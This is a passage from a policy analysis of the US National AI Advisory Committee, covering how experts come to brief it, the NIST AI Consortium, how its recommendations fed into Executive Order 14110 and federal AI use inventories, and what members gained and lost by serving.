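| AI safety involves social as well as technical problems | 12: Bogen, Conitzer, Inglis, Isaac, Jiang, Kneese, Kroll, Meserole, Narayanan, Raji, Srikumar, Venkatasubramanian |
| AI safety needs more empirical research | 6: Choi, Conitzer, Isaac, Narayanan, Srikumar, Venkatasubramanian |
| Assessing safety takes a range of methods | 7: Angwin, Bogen, Heidari, Isaac, Jiang, Kneese, Meserole |

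The first finding led to the first recommendation, which was that the US AI Safety Institute, then a new part of NIST, should treat safety as a broad field. The two passages share a sentence almost word for word. The second recommendation, that the government should fund more safety research, follows from the second finding. The recommendation also covers funding to study how people and institutions use AI systems, and cites the third finding as the reason.

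Some experts contributed specific material. Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School submitted a forthcoming paper, and the committee adopted its definition of a "sociotechnical" system, which includes the organizations around a technology. The committee cited William Isaac of Google DeepMind, along with a published study, for the figure that 86% of evaluations of generative AI assessed what a system could do, not its effects on people or society. It also noted a disagreement over whether companies test for harm to society, citing Angwin for the point that there was little evidence that they did and Angela Jiang of OpenAI for the opposing view.

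These citations do not show that the experts changed anyone's mind. The recommendations themselves cite no speaker. Their call for more research funding cites the committee's Year 1 report and a December 2023 recommendation, so the members already held part of this view before the briefing.

The experts had clear advantages over Larsen. They spoke about two months before the committee published its paper, and the working group that helped prepare the paper had planned their session. They also addressed questions the group wanted to answer. Larsen wrote uninvited, a day before a meeting, and his proposals would probably have required a new draft.

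Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, or whether any did. The topics overlapped but were not the same, and 15 people are harder to ignore than one. Members may have invited experts they expected to agree with. They may also have read Larsen's comment and found it useful without citing it.

The public had a chance to comment on the March briefing too. The Federal Register notice listed about 20 minutes for comments, but the agenda had no slot for them, and the May paper does not mention any.

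Timing may matter even for people who are not invited to speak. After a public meeting of the law enforcement subcommittee in January 2024, the subcommittee revised its draft plan of work in response to feedback, a month before the full committee voted on the plan. The minutes don't record who gave the feedback.

### How experts come to brief a committee

NAIAC's working groups organized the briefings. At the February 2024 meeting, the group on AI's future ran a panel on science, the safety and rights group ran one on data transparency, and the international group ran one on Latin America and the Caribbean. In its second-year report, NAIAC called its publications "direct outgrowths" of such public sessions and of its members' expertise.

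No public document explains how the groups chose individual speakers, but professional connections probably helped. Tamara Kneese, who spoke in March 2024, worked at Data & Society, whose director, Janet Haven, co-chaired the working group behind the panel. Rachel Mandelbaum, who spoke on science in February, taught at Carnegie Mellon University, as did Ramayya Krishnan, later listed as a chair of the group that had invited her. Busy volunteers tend to ask people whose work they know. This is not improper, but it means that an expert with no links to the members has to get their attention first.

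One way to take part without a seat is to answer a call like the February 2024 notice, in which the workforce group asked for expressions of interest in joining public discussions that year. IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers, replied with a six-page letter that answered the group's two questions in order and asked to join the discussions. It isn't known whether the group invited IEEE-USA. When there is no such call, an expert could email a working group's chair one relevant result and briefly explain how it bears on the group's current topic.

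NIST does not appear to advertise the role of non-voting subject matter expert. Someone who wants it would probably need a member or the DFO to ask for them, so giving a good briefing may be the best way to get it.

### The NIST AI Consortium

The NIST AI Consortium is a research partnership whose members help NIST develop ways to measure and test AI. It is not an advisory committee, and its members do not advise the President. NIST founded it as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and renamed it in May 2026, with more emphasis on innovation and adoption. NIST lists six task groups, including groups on methods for evaluating AI, standard forms for documenting AI systems, and chemical and biological security. One group writes early drafts of testing standards, which then go to private standards bodies. For a technical organization, joining the consortium may be a more direct way to shape how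 companies test AI than commenting to a committee.

Only organizations, including foreign ones, can join the consortium. They apply by sending a letter of interest describing their role, their expertise, and the data, products or services they would bring. NIST accepts letters all year and expects to review them about twice a year, choosing from complete applications first-come, first-served. Applying does not guarantee membership. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) report more than 600 letters in the first round, but the original consortium had just over 280 members.

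The instructions mention no fee, but members must sign a research agreement and contribute something useful, such as staff expertise, AI models or workshop space. The agreement must name everyone who takes part, even those who help informally or briefly. An independent researcher would therefore have to work through a member organization and be named in its agreement.

Membership also restricts what an organization can say in public. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* limit members to a set statement when they describe their involvement. Members must also send drafts of outside pieces, such as op-eds, to NIST for clearance before publishing them. This rule probably applies only to pieces about the consortium, but the wording is broad. A group that publicly criticizes federal AI policy should ask NIST what the rule covers before signing.

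## What the advice changed and what it did for those who gave it

Several of NAIAC's proposals later became federal policy, but other groups had often made the same proposals first. The best evidence that the committee made a difference is on the narrow question of which police uses of AI federal agencies must disclose. The main rewards for members were probably contacts and a working knowledge of government.

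### What the committee asked for

In a one-page summary from May 2024, NAIAC counted 26 public sessions, 18 recommendation memos and two annual reports. Its *Year 1 Report* (2023) set out 14 objectives and 24 actions on trustworthy AI, research, the workforce and international cooperation. Many of the actions concerned how the government organizes itself. The members wanted the President to appoint a director for the National AI Initiative Office, a post vacant since August 2022, and to give the office at least six permanent employees. They also wanted more money for NIST's AI work and shared computing power for researchers.

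NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) mostly summarizes the hearings and memos of the second year. Four of the memos bear directly on AI safety:

- In October 2023, NAIAC proposed a rapid response team, sponsored by several agencies, to monitor AI risks and work with companies and academics.
- The same month, it asked the government to encourage risk assessments of widely available generative AI systems, including those less advanced than the leading models.
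- In November 2023, it proposed a pilot system for reporting "adverse events", meaning harm from AI systems already in use. Developers, organizations that deploy AI and ordinary users could all file reports.
- In December 2023, it asked the government to set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST, to improve methods for measuring and evaluating AI.

The Year Two report marks only the last of these as carried out. That is weak evidence of the committee's influence, because the Commerce Department had announced the institute on November 1, 2023, a month before the memo. The memo may still have affected what the institute did.

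### The claim about Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, on October 30, 2023, about five months after the Year 1 report. In its May 2024 summary, NAIAC claimed that the order "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations" and gave eight examples. The table compares those examples with what the committee had asked for. The ratings in the last column are judgement calls.

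| Request in the Year 1 report | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A senior AI official at each major agency | Required agencies to designate a Chief AI Officer | Close |
| A plan for the National AI Research Resource, to give researchers computing power and data | Called for a pilot | Close |
| An Emerging Technology Council, perhaps led by the Vice President | Created a White House council for AI only | Partial |
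| A pilot in which at least three agencies use NIST's AI risk framework and report back within a year | Called on a range of agencies to adopt the framework | Partial |
| Lower barriers for foreign AI experts, including visa caps and green card quotas | Ordered a review of existing immigration routes | Partial |
| Wider alliances and a multinational AI research institute | Told officials to lead work on an international framework | Partial |
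| A degree-granting academy for digital civil servants | Told officials to set hiring priorities and speed up recruitment | Weak |
| An international coalition on AI for climate work | Told the Energy Department to expand partnerships on AI for science and energy | Weak |

The chief AI officers are the committee's strongest example. The Year 1 report suggested an executive order requiring agencies to designate a senior official, followed by a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, on how to choose and empower that person. Both steps happened, with OMB issuing its memo in March 2024.

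The idea was not entirely new, however. Under a 2020 executive order, agencies already had to name someone to coordinate their AI work, and the Year 1 report acknowledged that some agencies had a responsible AI officer. Its two-step method also came from a 2018 law on chief data officers. Much of the supporting analysis came from Ho's Stanford paper of December 2022, so White House staff could have read it there.

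The committee's later account also overstates the match. In 2023, the members gave "Chief AI Officer" as one possible title and said an existing technology chief could do the job. But in 2024, they wrote that they had "proposed the creation of Chief AI Officer roles."

Other groups deserve more credit for two of the remaining ideas. One is the technology council, for which the Year 1 report itself cited the National Security Commission on AI, two proposals in Congress and a think tank panel. The other is the research resource, for which the order credited the task force that had designed it. In April 2023, NAIAC's chair, Miriam Vogel, said the members had no difficulty endorsing the task force's plan.

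An endorsement from 26 prominent people may have helped, but no public evidence shows that it changed the order. The committee could also have taken ideas from the White House, whose officials briefed its working groups while the members were preparing the report.

### What survived the order's revocation

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. In April, OMB replaced its March 2024 memo, but agencies kept their chief AI officers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still lets those officers waive risk rules for particular AI systems.

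The research resource also kept official support in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a lasting organization to run it. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House AI Council lost its legal basis when the order was revoked. 18F, one of the digital service teams that the Year 1 report recommended strengthening, closed in March 2025.

The proposals that lasted had backing beyond NAIAC and were useful to both administrations. An adviser who wants a policy to outlast a president may do best to recommend one with support in both parties, though that makes it harder to claim credit.

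### One case in detail: the inventory of AI uses

Since 2020, most federal agencies have had to publish inventories of the AI they use, and NAIAC-LE noticed that those from police agencies were thin. The Justice Department's 2022 list was one page long and named only one FBI system, which sorts tips about crimes. It left out facial recognition, which the FBI had used for almost a decade.

The subcommittee suspected that systems were missing from the inventories because of two exceptions in the instructions to agencies. One covered AI in "common commercial products", such as word processors, and the other covered "sensitive" law enforcement uses. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the inventories in 2023, it found that the Justice Department had complied with the rules. GAO explained that the department had classed the missing systems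 as sensitive, a decision it could make without outside review.

NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the ‘Common Commercial Products’* (2024) recommended judging a tool by its purpose, not by whether anyone can buy it. An agency would not have to report that its staff use Microsoft Excel, but it would have to report an Excel model that predicts crime. NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the ‘Sensitive Law Enforcement’* (2024) proposed that agencies withhold information only if releasing it would substantially undermine an ongoing investigation or put someone at risk.

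OMB has since issued two sets of instructions, starting with *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* in August 2024.

| NAIAC's request | 2024 instructions | 2025 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| List commercial products when police use them in ways that affect rights or safety | Met and exceeded: the exception is gone | Met: agencies may group 20 ordinary uses but must list high-impact uses individually |
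| Withhold only what would harm an investigation or endanger people | Not met: agencies may withhold whatever the law exempts from disclosure | Not met, for the same reason |
| Document the reason for withholding | Met | Weakened: the form no longer asks for the reason |
| Get the Chief AI Officer's approval to withhold | Not required | Not required |

The Trump administration's 2025 instructions come closer than the 2024 ones to NAIAC's distinction between tools and purposes. Agencies can group together every use of facial recognition to unlock phones, but using it to identify suspects needs its own entry because that is not on the list of ordinary uses.

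NAIAC had less success with two related requests. *Require Public Use Policies for High-Risk AI* (2024) asked for published rules on each high-risk police tool, and *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI* (2024) asked for annual reports on how much agencies use such tools. OMB's full list of inventory questions for 2025 includes neither.

The timing is consistent with NAIAC having influenced the change on commercial products. Its members voted on the recommendation in February 2024. OMB's draft instructions the next month still excluded unmodified commercial products, but only for "routine productivity tasks", according to FedScoop's *White House releases final guidance for 2024 AI use case inventories* (2024). OMB dropped the exclusion altogether in August. The recommendation was also specific enough for an official to act on with little further work.

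But other groups also wanted more openness. The Policing Project, which works on police accountability, had complained to OMB that agencies were rushing to use AI with little transparency. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, had also sent OMB a comment, which NAIAC cited. FedScoop's *AI advisory committee wants law enforcement agencies to rethink use case inventory* (2024) reported that the Justice Department had begun adding systems to its list in the weeks before the vote. NAIAC probably contributed to the change, but nothing public shows how much.

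Several groups can sincerely claim the same success. NAIAC's Year Two report listed OMB's March 2024 memo as a result that matched four members' call for a focus on rights. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024) that the memo advanced practices EPIC had championed.

The new rules produced longer inventories, though not always more complete ones. The 2024 inventory eventually listed 2,133 uses across civilian agencies. FedScoop found that the Justice Department's 2024 list omitted the FBI's use of Amazon's image analysis software, Rekognition, which had been on the 2023 list. The FBI's entries rose from 19 in 2024 to 50 in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. Some of that increase may reflect greater use of AI. Critics say vague labels still make it hard to tell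 what the tools do.

### The January 2025 report and the AI Action Plan

NAIAC's report to the incoming Trump administration covered ten areas: the workforce, public understanding of AI, education, science, health, government, small business, AI governance, benefits for the public, and law enforcement. The report and the AI Action Plan, which the White House released on July 23, 2025, both called for help for workers displaced by AI, investment in AI for science, and better ways to evaluate AI systems.

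The overlap is weak evidence of influence. Trump ordered the plan on January 23, 2025, five days before NAIAC voted on its report. Many of the shared topics were also standard in AI policy, and the White House received thousands of other suggestions.

One request seems more likely to have led directly to action. According to Akin Gump's summary, NAIAC suggested that the White House call for public comment on AI priorities. The White House did so on February 6, nine days after the vote. But officials often seek comments on a national plan, so they may well have already intended to do this.

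On other points, the administration did not follow NAIAC's advice. NAIAC wanted NIST to adapt its AI risk framework for schools. In the Action Plan, the administration instead told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. NAIAC also hoped that, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the US would announce a list of AI priorities to benefit all Americans. Vice President JD Vance used his speech there to warn against excessive regulation.

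### Evidence from other committees

Influence is easier to measure when a committee votes on a specific decision. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared the votes of the Food and Drug Administration's drug committees from 2008 to 2015 with what the agency then did. The agency went against its advisers about 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, it was stricter than they had recommended.

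The drug agency's 78% figure is a poor guide to how often officials would follow NAIAC's advice. The agency asks its committees a defined question about one product and soon has to make a decision. NAIAC chose many of its own topics, and its recommendations often needed action from several agencies or money from Congress. The 78% also measures agreement rather than influence, because the agency and its advisers look at the same trial data and might have reached the same view separately.

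Susan Moffitt's book *Making Policy Public* (2014) is more useful for NAIAC. She argues that officials open their work to public committees when they need outside knowledge or cooperation to carry out a policy. The inventory case fits that pattern, since OMB was already rewriting its instructions. A general report to a new administration fits it much less well.

### What members gained

Members have said that serving on the committee taught them how government works. At the event recorded in Brookings' *The Future of AI* (2023), Reggie Townsend of the software company SAS said the committee was his first experience of government work and that he had learned existing laws might already cover many harms from AI. Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon had never sat on a policy committee before. Vogel said that policymakers understood technology better than their reputation suggested. All four speakers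 were serving members speaking in public, so they had little reason to complain.

Members also gained contacts by serving on the committee. The Year 1 report thanks six federal agencies and the White House for briefing the working groups. At the Brookings event, an aide to a member of Congress asked the panel how to reach workers unlikely to return to school, the kind of question few experts get without seeking it out.

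Some members gained publicity and publications. FedScoop interviewed two NAIAC-LE members, Farhang Heydari and Jane Bambauer, about the inventory recommendations. Duke University's research database lists one of the recommendations, Aguilar, Bak and colleagues' *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the 'Common Commercial Products'* (2024), as a journal article by ten subcommittee members. Its argument is about two pages long, so an academic hiring committee would probably give it little weight.

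It is hard to say how much any of this helped members' careers. Most were already senior, and such people tend to receive further invitations anyway. A seat would probably be most useful to someone eminent in a technical field but unknown in Washington.

### What service cost them

The largest burden on members was time, perhaps three weeks in a busy year. They also had to accept a narrow role. When someone at the Brookings event asked about Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post, Vogel said the committee had not discussed repealing it. That was a matter for Congress, and the committee advised the President. An expert who mainly wants to change legislation may find this frustrating.

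Members can also become associated with one administration. In November 2023, NAIAC published a statement supporting Executive Order 14110, which the next president revoked on his first day in office. No member is known to have lost work because of this, but the association is a risk for candidates who hope to advise both parties.

The written record has also become harder to find. NAIAC used to publish its papers on ai.gov, a White House website. NIST now links to copies that the Internet Archive saved on January 21, 2025. One paper, on AI and American workers, is available only by email, and its entry misspells the committee's address. Members should keep their own copies of anything they may want to show a future employer.

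### How a seat compares with other routes

No study has directly compared a NAIAC seat with other ways of working on AI policy, so most of this comparison is judgement. A staff post in an agency probably gives a person more influence over the text of a policy. OMB's staff wrote the inventory rules and could accept or ignore what NAIAC sent them. However, a staff post is a full-time job and usually allows less freedom to speak in public.

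A fellowship that places someone in an agency or a congressional office for a year or two offers some of the same access. It suits people early in their careers and usually pays. Fellows also learn more about daily government work than they could from a few public meetings a year.

Advising an agency directly takes the least effort, and there is better evidence that it changes policy. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) responds to 208 written submissions on a draft of its March 2024 memo. OMB explained which suggestions it accepted and why it rejected others. For example, some commenters worried that chief AI officers could too easily excuse agencies from the risk rules. In response, OMB required the officers to recertify each waiver every year and publish a summary of it. The Trump administration's 2025 instructions kept the public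 summaries.

A person could have written one of those submissions in a few days. But OMB's reply refers to the writers only as "commenters", so even someone who influenced OMB would have trouble proving it.
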